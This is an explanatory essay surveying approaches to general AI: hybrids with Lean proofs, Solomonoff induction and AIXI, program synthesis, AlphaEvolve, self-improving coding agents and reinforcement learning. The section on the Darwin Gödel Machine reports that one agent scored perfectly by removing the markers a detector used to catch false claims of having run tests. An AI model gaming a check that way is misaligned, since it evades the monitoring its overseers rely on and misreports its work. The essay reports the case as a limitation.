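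AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in July 2024, covers more of mathematics and gives its symbolic part a narrower role. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A neural network proposes the next step, Lean either rejects it or returns what remains to be proved, and a search procedure explores the most promising lines. A completed proof earns a reward, and training makes the steps that led to it more likely. Few people write Lean, so DeepMind used another language model to turn about a million problems in ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements for AlphaProof to practice on.

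At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a new version of AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Their 28 points out of 42 would have earned a silver medal, one point short of gold. However, people had translated the questions into Lean by hand, and the systems took up to three days to solve the problems, whereas students had two sessions of four and a half hours. The translation matters because Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement means the same as the question in English.

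Lean also depends on human knowledge. Its main library, which AlphaProof uses, contains more than a million lines of definitions and proofs, most of them written by volunteers. It resembles Cyc in this respect but has been far more successful, probably because mathematicians agree on exact definitions and their theorems don't have unlisted exceptions.

A year later, language models did better without a formal checker. At the 2025 olympiad, an advanced version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the questions and wrote their proofs in English, within the students' time limits. But human mathematicians had to grade the proofs, which becomes a serious burden when a model produces long, unfamiliar arguments. Researchers therefore also use formal checking on the work of general language models.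 In January 2026, OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from Harmonic that writes Lean proofs, together settled an open problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős with a proof that Lean had checked.

### The case for hybrids

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of relying on neural networks alone, wants to combine them with explicit rules well beyond mathematics. Networks are good at recognising patterns, but he and other supporters of hybrids argue that they are unreliable on questions unlike those in their training. An explicit rule applies to any case that meets its conditions, however unfamiliar. Developers can correct individual errors in a network, but Marcus expects similar ones to follow. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the vast majority of respondents also said that neural networks would not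 be enough to match human intelligence.

Some of the evidence for his view is out of date. In 2023 Marcus and Lenat described asking GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to translate a sentence about touching a blue object into Cyc's formal language. The result looked right at first, but it implied that the date was touching the object. GPT-3's mistakes are weak evidence of what later models can do.

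Work by Jiayuan Mao, then at MIT, is more persuasive. She used a neural network to recognise objects in a picture and a symbolic program to answer questions about them, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. By her account, a network alone would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99 per cent accuracy, while her hybrid needed a tenth as many and still reached 92 per cent with a hundredth. This is a large reduction, but the task's objects and relations are easy to list in advance.

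Joining the neural and symbolic parts is generally difficult because, when a rule can only succeed or fail, there is no way to tell from the result which small change to a network's weights would reduce the error. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has called neurosymbolic methods "incompatible" with the way networks learn. One solution is to replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Another is to use the symbolic part to generate rewards, as AlphaProof does with Lean.

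Engineers can also leave the symbolic part outside the network, as a tool. A language model that writes a short Python program to do arithmetic and then reads the answer is a hybrid by most definitions. Marcus's definition of neurosymbolic systems is broad enough to include many ordinary chatbots. Their success would show that symbolic tools are useful, which few people deny, but not that AGI needs symbols in its basic design.

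Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who runs the startup Unreasonable Labs, told the publication Transformer that a language model is like a very dense net, which has small holes however finely it is woven. He thinks that people keep revising a graph of connected concepts, and that our ancestors arrived at ideas such as number and entropy this way. A language model's weights are fixed once training ends, so in his view it can only recombine what it has stored. He wants to add a symbolic procedure whose concepts can change.

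The premise about fixed weights does not prove this. Turing's theoretical computer has a fixed control unit, but it can compute anything computable because it writes on a tape and reads back what it wrote. A language model can likewise write down a new definition and reason with it for the rest of a session, or save it in a file for later. Cao might reply that models do this badly, which experiments could test.

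The experiments so far don't settle the question. Unreasonable Labs says that an engineer asked its system for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and that the system produced a successful design based on the layered scales of a butterfly's wing. When Transformer's reporter and editor gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, it produced something similar that looked passable to them, though they are not engineers and did not test it. Scientists have published work on such structures for decades, so either system could have drawn on that work.

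To test whether a hybrid can invent a concept that its language model could not have found alone, researchers could train the model only on literature from before a certain date, run it with and without the symbolic part, and see whether only the hybrid finds an idea that scientists introduced later. Even if only the hybrid succeeded, a larger model, or the same one given more time, might still find the idea alone.

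## Searching for programs: universal induction, program synthesis and evolution

AlphaProof uses a neural network to suggest steps in a proof and Lean to reject the bad ones. Program search applies the same approach to whole programs. Researchers generate many candidates, score each one and keep the best. A candidate might be a sorting routine, a rule that explains some data, or the code of an AI system. If any program has general intelligence, a long enough search will generate it. But there are about 10^301 strings of just 1,000 bits, and most useful programs are longer than that, so researchers need good guesses about what to try first. They also need a scoring method that can distinguish the right program from the others.

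### An ideal that no computer can run

In the early 1960s the American researcher Ray Solomonoff worked out how to predict any sequence if computing power were unlimited. Suppose a sequence begins 2, 4, 6, 8. A short program that prints the even numbers fits, and its next number is 10. But as Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence*, the formula 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 fits just as well, and its next number is 58. Solomonoff induction considers every program whose output begins with the data. It gives a program of l bits a weight of 2^(−l), so each extra bit halves the weight, and then combines the programs' predictions according to their weights. The number 10 gets the most weight because the program for even numbers is shorter. This turns Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits, into a formula.

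Solomonoff proved that if a computable process generates the sequence, the squared errors in the method's predicted probabilities have a finite expected total, even over an infinite sequence. His upper bound on that total is proportional to the length of the shortest program for the process.

Acting is harder than predicting, because actions change what happens next. Around 2000 Marcus Hutter added actions and rewards to Solomonoff's theory. The result, AIXI, is an imaginary agent that receives observations and numerical rewards from an unknown environment. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as possible, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. After each observation it adjusts the weights according to how well each environment predicted what happened. It then considers every way of acting from that point on, averages the expected reward of each over all the environments,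 and takes the first action of the best plan.

Hutter and Shane Legg used the same ideas to measure intelligence. Informally, they define it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of events.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward. The sum Σ covers every computable environment whose total reward cannot exceed 1.
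- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose there were only two environments, with shortest programs of 3 bits and 5 bits. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that scored 0.8 in the simpler environment and 0.4 in the other would have a Υ of 0.8/8 + 0.4/32 = 0.1125. An agent with these scores reversed would get 0.4/8 + 0.8/32 = 0.075. Both agents average 0.6, but the first has a higher Υ because it does better in the simpler environment.

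Even a brilliant specialist scores badly on Υ. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov at chess, below a very basic agent that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards, because the basic agent can gain something in almost any environment. AIXI has the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter are unsure how people would do, since much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses. A machine could therefore beat people on Υ and still fall far short of AGI.

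Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because confirming K for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which ones do. The length of any known description of the environment sets an upper limit on K, but researchers generally cannot prove that no shorter description exists. AIXI has the same problem, and even if every value of K were known, averaging over every possible future would take an impossible amount of computation.

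The measure also depends on the reference machine. If a different machine encoded the example's 3-bit environment in 5 bits and its 5-bit environment in 3, the two agents would swap scores. Changing machines can alter K by no more than a fixed number of bits, because each machine can run a program that simulates the other. But a difference of 100 bits changes a weight by a factor of about 10^30. Legg and Hutter expect the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, though they concede that nobody has found an elegant solution. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a badly chosen machine can make even AIXI perform badly. AIXI can start out assigning such a high probability to losing all future reward if it departs from one way of behaving that it never tries anything else, and so never gathers the evidence that would correct it.

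*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the measure Υ. Nothing guarantees that the environments people care about have short programs. An ordinary office would take an enormous program to describe, so its weight in Υ would be practically zero. This is a bigger problem for Υ, which adds up scores from environments nobody will ever meet, than for Solomonoff's predictor, which only compares programs that fit the data.

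Researchers have built rough approximations. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller family of predictors, and the search over all futures with random sampling. Their agent learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a simplified Pac-Man from experience, without being given the rules. That year Legg and Veness also estimated Υ by testing agents in environments generated from random programs, and the more sophisticated agents generally scored higher. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind trained neural networks to predict more like Solomonoff's method, using the output of random programs as training data. Larger networks did better.

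All of these were small problems. The theory describes a perfect search, and Legg and Hutter deliberately ignore how much computation it would take. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they write, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. That is reasonable for a definition, but anyone who wants to build a machine has to consider the computation required.

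### Short programs from a few examples

Program synthesis makes the search practical by restricting the language and requiring only that the program fit a few pairs of inputs and outputs. Microsoft Excel has included a version called Flash Fill since 2013. If a user types "J. Smith" next to "John Smith", Flash Fill finds a small text-editing program and applies it to the rest of the column.

A grid puzzle shows how the search works. Here R is a red square, B is a blue one, and dots are empty. The solver has two examples:

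```
R . .        . . B
. . .   →    . . .
. . .        . . .

. . .        . . .
R . .   →    . . B
. . .        . . .
```

Suppose the program can use four operations: mirror the grid left to right, mirror it top to bottom, turn it a quarter clockwise, and change red to blue. No single operation explains the first example, because the square has both moved and changed colour. Of the 16 programs with two operations, four fit. They combine the colour change, in either order, with the left-right mirror or the quarter turn. The second example rules out the quarter turn, which would put the square in the middle of the top row. The two remaining programs always give the same answer. If a new grid has red squares in the first two places of the top row, both put blue squares in the last two.

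A longer program could store the two answers and look them up. It would fit the examples perfectly but be useless on a new grid. Searching the shortest programs first avoids this, and is a version of Occam's razor that a computer can apply.

The number of candidate programs explodes, as the number of chains of rules does in symbolic reasoning. In 2020 the winning entry in a contest on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of such puzzles designed by the AI researcher François Chollet, searched combinations of hand-written operations and solved only about a fifth of the hidden puzzles.

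DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, reduced the explosion in the number of possible programs by inventing its own operations. In each cycle, it first searched for programs that solved its tasks, with a neural network suggesting which operations to try. Then it looked for fragments that recurred in its solutions and added them to its library as new operations. Finally it "dreamed", training the network on random programs built from the library. As the library grew, programs that would once have taken dozens of steps took only a few. DreamCoder learned to sort lists of numbers this way. Ellis and colleagues estimated that a brute-force search using only the original operations would have taken more than 10^70 years to find the same program. But people still had to choose the starting operations for each kind of task.

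In January 2025 Chollet and Mike Knoop announced Ndea, a laboratory meant to turn program synthesis into a route to AGI. Chollet argues that neural networks recognise patterns well but need a lot of data, whereas program search can find an exact rule from a handful of examples but has too many candidates to test. Ndea plans to use networks to guide the search towards promising programs.

Language models offer a quick way to do this because they have learned from enough code to write plausible Python programs without needing a small set of special operations. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had GPT-4o write thousands of programs for each grid puzzle and used the puzzle's examples to choose among them. SOAR, a 2025 system by Julien Pourcel and colleagues, also trained its language model on the model's own attempts. A program that fails on one puzzle is still a correct solution to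 a different puzzle whose answers are the program's outputs, so SOAR could use failed attempts as training examples too. It solved 52 per cent of a public set of ARC-AGI puzzles using models that anyone can download.

Two systems from September 2025 took this further. Eric Pang gave a language model a growing library of programs, as in DreamCoder, so that those written for one puzzle could help with later ones. Jeremy Berman had previously evolved Python programs, but he got better results by evolving English instructions for the model to carry out. Some rules, such as continuing a pattern behind an obstacle, are easy to state in English but awkward to code. The disadvantage is that a language model can misapply an instruction, while a computer runs Python exactly.

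### Evolution as a search method

When no program fits perfectly, a search can still find one that is better than those before it. Evolutionary algorithms do this with the three parts of Darwin's theory. The algorithm starts with a population of programs and scores each one. It keeps the better ones (selection) and copies them (inheritance), with random changes or a mixture of parts from two parents (variation). It then repeats the cycle with the new programs. Turing had suggested something similar for his child machine. In 2006 NASA flew a small antenna designed by an evolutionary algorithm, with wires bent into a shape that an engineer would be unlikely to draw.

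Random changes usually break a computer program, though they work well enough on the angles of a wire. In *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, Erden and Faltings (2025) argue that genetic algorithms can tune a predefined structure but, with few exceptions, cannot create new ones. Biology does better, they argue, because a genome encodes processes of growth instead of a blueprint, so a small genetic change can produce a large and coherent change in the body. For example, biologists have made fairly complete eyes grow on a fly's wings by changing how its genes are regulated.

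A language model can make large, coherent changes to programs. It can rename a variable everywhere it occurs, or replace one method of optimisation with another and adjust the code around it. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models for this purpose. The user supplies a program that works, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which runs a candidate and returns one or more scores. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop with four steps:

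1. Pick a parent program from a database, along with a few others for inspiration.
2. Put them into a prompt with their scores, and ask a language model for an improvement.
3. Apply the suggested edit and run the evaluator, starting with easy tests so that bad programs fail cheaply.
4. Store the new program and its scores in the database, which preserves some variety as well as the best programs.

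AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The schoolbook method uses 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 matrix of smaller blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve's method was the first improvement in 56 years that worked for ordinary numbers and could also be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. It used complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1, but mathematicians published a version without them within weeks.

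Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent and beat it on about 20 per cent. It usually evolved search methods rather than the answers themselves, and each method might get 1,000 seconds to improve on the best answer so far. Early methods made large improvements to crude answers, and later ones specialised in fine adjustments. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 spheres to touch a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record. Some of its records did not last. It raised a bound in a problem about sums and differences of sets from 1.1446 to 1.1584, and Robert Gerbicz raised the bound to 1.173 within weeks.

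Google also uses one evolved formula to assign jobs to machines in its data centres, so that fewer machines run out of memory while their processors sit idle. This recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources. Another evolved program sped up a calculation used to train Gemini and cut the total training time by 1 per cent. Gemini was the language model inside AlphaEvolve, so the system slightly sped up the production of its own successors. Rapid self-improvement would require a continuing series of many more such savings.

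Part of AlphaEvolve's success comes from its language models, which learned from human code and mathematics. FunSearch, its 2023 predecessor from DeepMind, used small models, evolved 10 to 20 lines at a time and needed millions of suggestions. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines with thousands of suggestions, and its results were worse when Novikov and colleagues used only one small model. Evolution also helps, since the results were worse when they repeatedly gave the models the original program instead of the improved ones.

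Others have since extended the work. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports using AlphaEvolve to establish new limits on how closely any fast algorithm can approximate the best solution to some hard problems, including a version of the travelling salesman problem. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to encryption that allows calculations on data without decrypting it. The method does not depend on Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

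The need for an automated evaluator is a more serious limitation. AlphaEvolve cannot work on a problem if someone has to judge each attempt by hand or run a laboratory experiment. Even in mathematics, writing a good evaluator is hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. People were still doing much of the work of defining success, and a search for general intelligence would need a far broader definition than any of these problems did.

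### Evolving the searcher

Evolution can also be applied to AI systems themselves. In 2019 the AI researcher Jeff Clune observed that most of the field was trying to invent the components of intelligence one at a time, hoping to combine them later. He proposed searching for a whole intelligent system instead, using AI-generating algorithms that would automate the design of a neural network's architecture, its learning method, and the environments in which it learns.

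Automating the creation of environments matters because a system eventually stops learning anything new from a fixed set of tasks. POET, a program that Clune and colleagues published in 2019, generated obstacle courses for simulated walkers, kept the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard, and tested walkers from one course on another. Some walkers learned to cross terrain that walkers trained on it directly could not, because they had learned useful skills on other courses that nobody had planned as preparation.

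The Darwin Gödel Machine applies similar ideas to programs that write code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces to Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2003. A Gödel machine would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are practically impossible for a complicated AI system, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced them with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025).

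Their system began with one coding agent, a language model with software that lets it read, edit and run code. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive, usually one that scored well and had few descendants. The agent examined records of its performance, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. If the resulting agent could still edit code, it joined the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems from real software projects, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. On another benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

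In one comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the original agent made every change, and progress soon tapered off, which suggests that better agents were also better at improving agents. In another, the system kept only the latest agent instead of an archive, so one bad change could hold back all later progress. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored worse than their own parents, so a search that accepted only immediate improvements would not have found that agent.

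The language model never changed, so all the gains came from the harness, the software around the model. The improvements included a more precise editing tool and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best. The gains carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had played no part in the search. With that model, the original agent scored 19 per cent and the evolved one 59.5 per cent. However, a better harness cannot supply all the knowledge that the model lacks. Each SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and the result still fell short of the best commercial systems.

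Some of the search procedure was also fixed, including the human-written step that decides what an agent should improve next. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this step editable too. They reasoned that getting better at coding helps an agent rewrite its own code, but getting better at poetry probably would not. Their system improved at reviewing scientific papers and at designing rewards for simulated robots. It also developed techniques, such as keeping a memory of earlier results, that helped when the researchers moved it to grading mathematics. They do not claim to have shown that improvement accelerates or continues without limit. The language model, the tasks and the scoring were still fixed.

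Researchers have also changed how the system chooses parents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how productive all its descendants are, so a mediocre agent may be worth keeping if its descendants are good.

All these systems can also learn to exploit a flawed score. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, reported a side experiment meant to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run tests. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector used to catch false claims. Evolving cleverer agents would not fix this, because they would probably find more such loopholes.

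### What our own evolution shows

Supporters of the evolutionary route point out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight or any understanding of brains. They argue that engineers should be able to do the same with less effort, because they can plan ahead and, as Turing noted, trace the causes of failure. The roboticist Hans Moravec made versions of this argument from the 1970s, and the philosopher David Chalmers made another in 2010.

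AlphaEvolve adds little to this argument, because its language model uses what people already know about programming to guide the changes. A search that started without such knowledge, as evolution did, might have to repeat much more of evolution's work.

Repeating all of evolution would take far more computation than is available. In 2012 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom considered simulating a billion years of nervous systems, with about 10^25 neurons alive at a time. Finishing in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second, depending on how detailed the simulation of each neuron must be. The Frontier supercomputer performs about 10^18. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, estimated the total computation at about 10^41 operations, which would take Frontier about three million billion years.

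Engineers could avoid much of this computation. They would not have to wait for generations to grow up, or evolve immune systems, and they could reward intelligence directly, whereas natural selection favoured it only when it helped an animal leave descendants. But these estimates cover only the nervous systems. The simulated animals would also need an environment complex enough to make intelligence useful, and simulating it could add a great deal of computation.

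Shulman and Bostrom also raised a deeper problem in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* Anyone who asks whether intelligence can evolve must live on a planet where it did. If intelligence evolved on only one suitable planet in 10^20, and the universe had 10^22 such planets, about 100 of them would have intelligent inhabitants. They would all see that intelligence had evolved on their own planet, but they would be wrong to conclude that evolution reliably produces minds like theirs. The computing estimates would also be too low, because they include only the computation for the one attempt that worked and leave out around 10^20 that failed.

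How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. On one view, you should reason as if you were a random member of all the observers who actually exist. Whether intelligence is common or extremely rare, every observer finds that it evolved on their own planet, so this fact alone favours neither theory. On another view, your existence is evidence for theories on which there are more observers. If intelligence evolved on one planet in ten, there would be 10^19 times as many inhabited planets as in the example, so this view strongly favours the theory that intelligence evolves easily. Critics think this gives far too much weight to any theory that predicts a huge number of observers.

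Shulman and Bostrom also looked for evidence in the history of life that would help on either view. Octopuses and crows solve problems and use tools, and our last common ancestor with the octopus, more than 500 million years ago, had at most a very simple nervous system. We would still exist if octopuses had stayed stupid, so our existence does not account for their intelligence. Their intelligence therefore suggests that getting from simple nerves to flexible problem-solving does not take extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the objection can be moderately or wholly defused, depending on which view of observers is right, though other problems with the argument remain. The octopus provides little evidence about the earliest steps, such as the origin of life and of complex cells, because we share those steps with it. It also doesn't show how hard it was to get from an animal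 that solves problems to one with language, which has happened only once as far as anyone knows.

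## Learning from reward

Evolution improves a species over many generations, but an animal can also improve within its lifetime by repeating what has worked. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent does something similar. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns which actions bring more of it. Turing planned to train his child machine partly in this way. Program search usually scores a whole candidate program at once, whereas a reinforcement learner estimates which of its actions led to the reward.

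### States, actions and values

A robot vacuum cleaner is an example of an agent that can learn from reward. Its state is its current situation, such as its position and remaining battery. An action is anything it can do in that state, such as turning left or returning to its dock. The reward is a number it receives after each action, perhaps 1 for a newly cleaned patch of floor and −10 for a flat battery. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The value of a state, V(s), is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows its policy. Delayed rewards usually count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a number γ between 0 and 1, so if γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives after a two-step delay counts as 8.1.

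The difficulty is that rewards often come long after the actions that earned them. A chess player who resigns on move 60 may have made the fatal mistake on move 20. Temporal-difference learning, the method that Sutton and Barto developed in the 1980s, corrects each prediction by using the next one:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here s is the state the agent has just left, s′ is the state it has reached, and r is the reward it received on the way. The learning rate α controls how far the estimate moves. Suppose V(s) = 2, r = 1, V(s′) = 5, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The agent expected 2, but the reward and the discounted value of the new state add up to 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The prediction error, the part in brackets, is 3.5. The agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way, to 2.35. The next time it passes through s, the higher value will raise its estimate for the state before s, so credit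 for a reward gradually spreads back to the actions that led to it.

To improve its policy, the agent favours actions that lead to high-value states. It also has to try other actions sometimes, or it would never discover anything better than its first success. Large problems such as chess have too many positions to list in a table, so a neural network estimates their values instead. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained such a network on about 1.5 million games of backgammon against itself, and it nearly matched the best human players.

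The same prediction error seems to occur in the brain. In experiments by the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz, a monkey's dopamine neurons fired when it unexpectedly received juice. Once the monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, the neurons fired at the signal instead of the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped below its usual rate. These responses match the positive, zero and negative errors that the formula predicts. Transformer calls the two algorithms the same, which is a slight overstatement, because dopamine neurons also respond to novelty and movement, and some neuroscientists dispute the theory. Sutton and Barto did not copy neurons, but they had drawn on psychologists' theories of how animals learn, so the match was not pure coincidence.

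### AlphaZero

AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol, began by imitating human moves in about 30 million positions. Its successor AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind announced in December 2017, started with only the rules. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each legal move, plus a value between −1 (certain loss) and 1 (certain win). The network's weights are random at first, so its early outputs don't help it choose good moves.

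AlphaZero improves on this advice by looking ahead. It uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which, as Plaat recounts, upset the accepted wisdom in 2006 by deliberately leaving some moves out of the search. During training AlphaZero explores 800 lines of play before each move. At every position along a line, it picks the move with the highest

Q + cP√N / (1 + n).

Q is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through that move, and P is the probability that the network gave the move. N is the number of times the search has visited the position, n is the number of times it has tried the move, and c is a number that sets the balance between the two terms. The second term favours moves with a high P, but it shrinks as the search tries them, so the search shifts towards moves with a high Q.

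Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and the search tries them 200, 560 and 40 times. The second move now looks best, and AlphaZero will probably play it. After the game, training moves the network's probabilities for these moves closer to 25, 70 and 5 per cent. Training also moves the network's value for the position towards the game's result, 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The improved network then guides a better search, which produces better moves for it to learn from.

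In 2018 Silver and colleagues published results against the strongest specialised programs:

| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero's result | Self-play games | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | 44 million | 9 hours |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | Elmo | Won 91 per cent | 24 million | 12 hours |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | Won 61 per cent | 140 million | 13 days |

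The training times are short only because DeepMind used about 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. AlphaZero's selective search is more impressive, as it examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. Newell and Simon were right that it helps to know which branches to examine, but AlphaZero learned this instead of getting it from people.

Games suit this method unusually well. Their rules are exact, so the result is always clear, and a computer can simulate millions of games perfectly with little computation for each. Self-play also gives the program an opponent of its own strength at every stage. AlphaZero used the same general algorithm for all three games, but it had to train a separate network for each, so training on chess did not help it play Go.

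The video game StarCraft II was harder because players cannot see the whole map and have far more possible actions. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level in 2019, but it first learned to imitate human players from recorded games. It did much worse in tests without those recordings, because pure trial and error rarely produced the long sequences of sensible actions that the game requires.

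Self-play can also leave gaps in a program's skill. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to find weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program that learned much as AlphaZero did. The opponent eventually won more than 97 per cent of its games, mostly by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing it. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, learned the tactic and beat a KataGo program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. Millions of games had not taught KataGo to defend against a threat that an amateur could see, probably because it never faced that threat when playing itself.

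### Whether reward is enough

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, proposed that all the abilities we associate with intelligence could arise from maximising reward. A squirrel that maximises the food it eats has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them, and deal with rival squirrels. According to a McGill University lecture on the paper, researchers usually give each ability its own objective, such as recognising objects or predicting the next word, and then find it very hard to combine them. Silver and colleagues suggested that a single reward in a rich enough environment would produce the abilities together. They concluded that a powerful reinforcement learner could become an AGI, though they did not promise that it would learn quickly.

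The AI researcher Herbert Roitblat objected that this was too vague to mean much. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), he complained that Silver and colleagues had repeatedly asserted their thesis instead of offering specific evidence. He has a point, because one can describe any behaviour as maximising some reward, even if the reward is just for behaving in exactly that way. The hypothesis becomes interesting when the reward is simple and the complexity of the behaviour comes from the environment. AlphaZero is good evidence for this in board games, and human evolution is suggestive, but neither shows that engineers could build a suitable environment for general intelligence.

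The idea that rewards can express every goal also faces a mathematical objection. Suppose an agent must choose left or right in each of two rooms, and we want it to make the same choice in both. If the reward depends only on the current room and action, it can't make both matching policies optimal without making the mismatched ones optimal too. Both matching policies are optimal only if left and right are equally good in each room, and then choosing left in one and right in the other is just as good. David Abel and colleagues, including two of the four people who wrote *Reward is enough*, published a general analysis of such cases in 2021. In this example, reward can express the goal if the state includes the agent's earlier choice, but someone has to notice the problem first to make that change.

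In their published reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, Peter Vamplew and colleagues argued that the reward should be a list of numbers, one for each objective, rather than a single number. They made the same case on safety grounds in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (2022). A single number can rule out a good compromise. Suppose a delivery robot has three plans. The first scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, the second scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and the third scores 4 for both. A sensible manager might choose the third. But if the reward is a weighted average of speed and safety, the third plan never gets the highest reward, because it always averages 4 and at least one of the others averages 5 or more, whatever the weights. Using the lower of the two scores as the reward would fix this while keeping a single number, but only if the designer already knows which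 compromise is acceptable. An agent that has learned from the combined score may also have to learn again when priorities change.

### Experience instead of human data

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton predict that agents will become superhuman mainly by learning from their own experience, because human data is running out and cannot contain discoveries that people have not made. An agent would learn over months or years instead of in short, separate conversations. Its rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as exam results, carbon dioxide levels or a user's heart rate, instead of from a person's opinion of its answers. The user would still set the overall goal and could correct the choice of measurements.

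Silver is now trying to build this at his London company, Ineffable Intelligence. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest first funding round in European history, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Its investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe the planned system as a "superlearner" that discovers everything from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs through its own actions. It would not start by training on human text, and it would not imitate anyone. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that in June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, including Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

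Constantin's *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* (2026) reports that Ineffable had no product in September 2026. FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* found no papers, benchmark results or demonstrations, and gave a median forecast of February 2028 for the first of these. Its most likely subject for that release was games or simulated environments, at 33 per cent, which would mostly repeat Silver's earlier work. The funding shows that investors trust Silver's record, but it isn't evidence that the method works outside games.

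Ineffable intends to train its agents in simulated worlds. The "big world hypothesis" of Sutton, who has co-founded a separate company called Oak Lab, gives a reason to doubt this part of the plan. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises the hypothesis: the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep updating what it has learned. If Sutton is right, Ineffable's agents will have more to learn when they leave the simulations. The simulations also reintroduce human knowledge, since people have to decide what they contain.

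Other recent methods reduce the need for human data in parts of training. In October 2025, Junhyuk Oh, Silver and colleagues described a system that discovered its own learning rule, based on which versions helped agents earn more reward. The rule outperformed human-designed rules on a standard set of 57 Atari games and also worked well on games not used to discover it. In May 2025, Andrew Zhao and colleagues presented Absolute Zero, in which a language model invents programming problems and learns by solving them. A computer runs the code to check the answers. This stage needed no human-written problems, but the model had already learned from human text.

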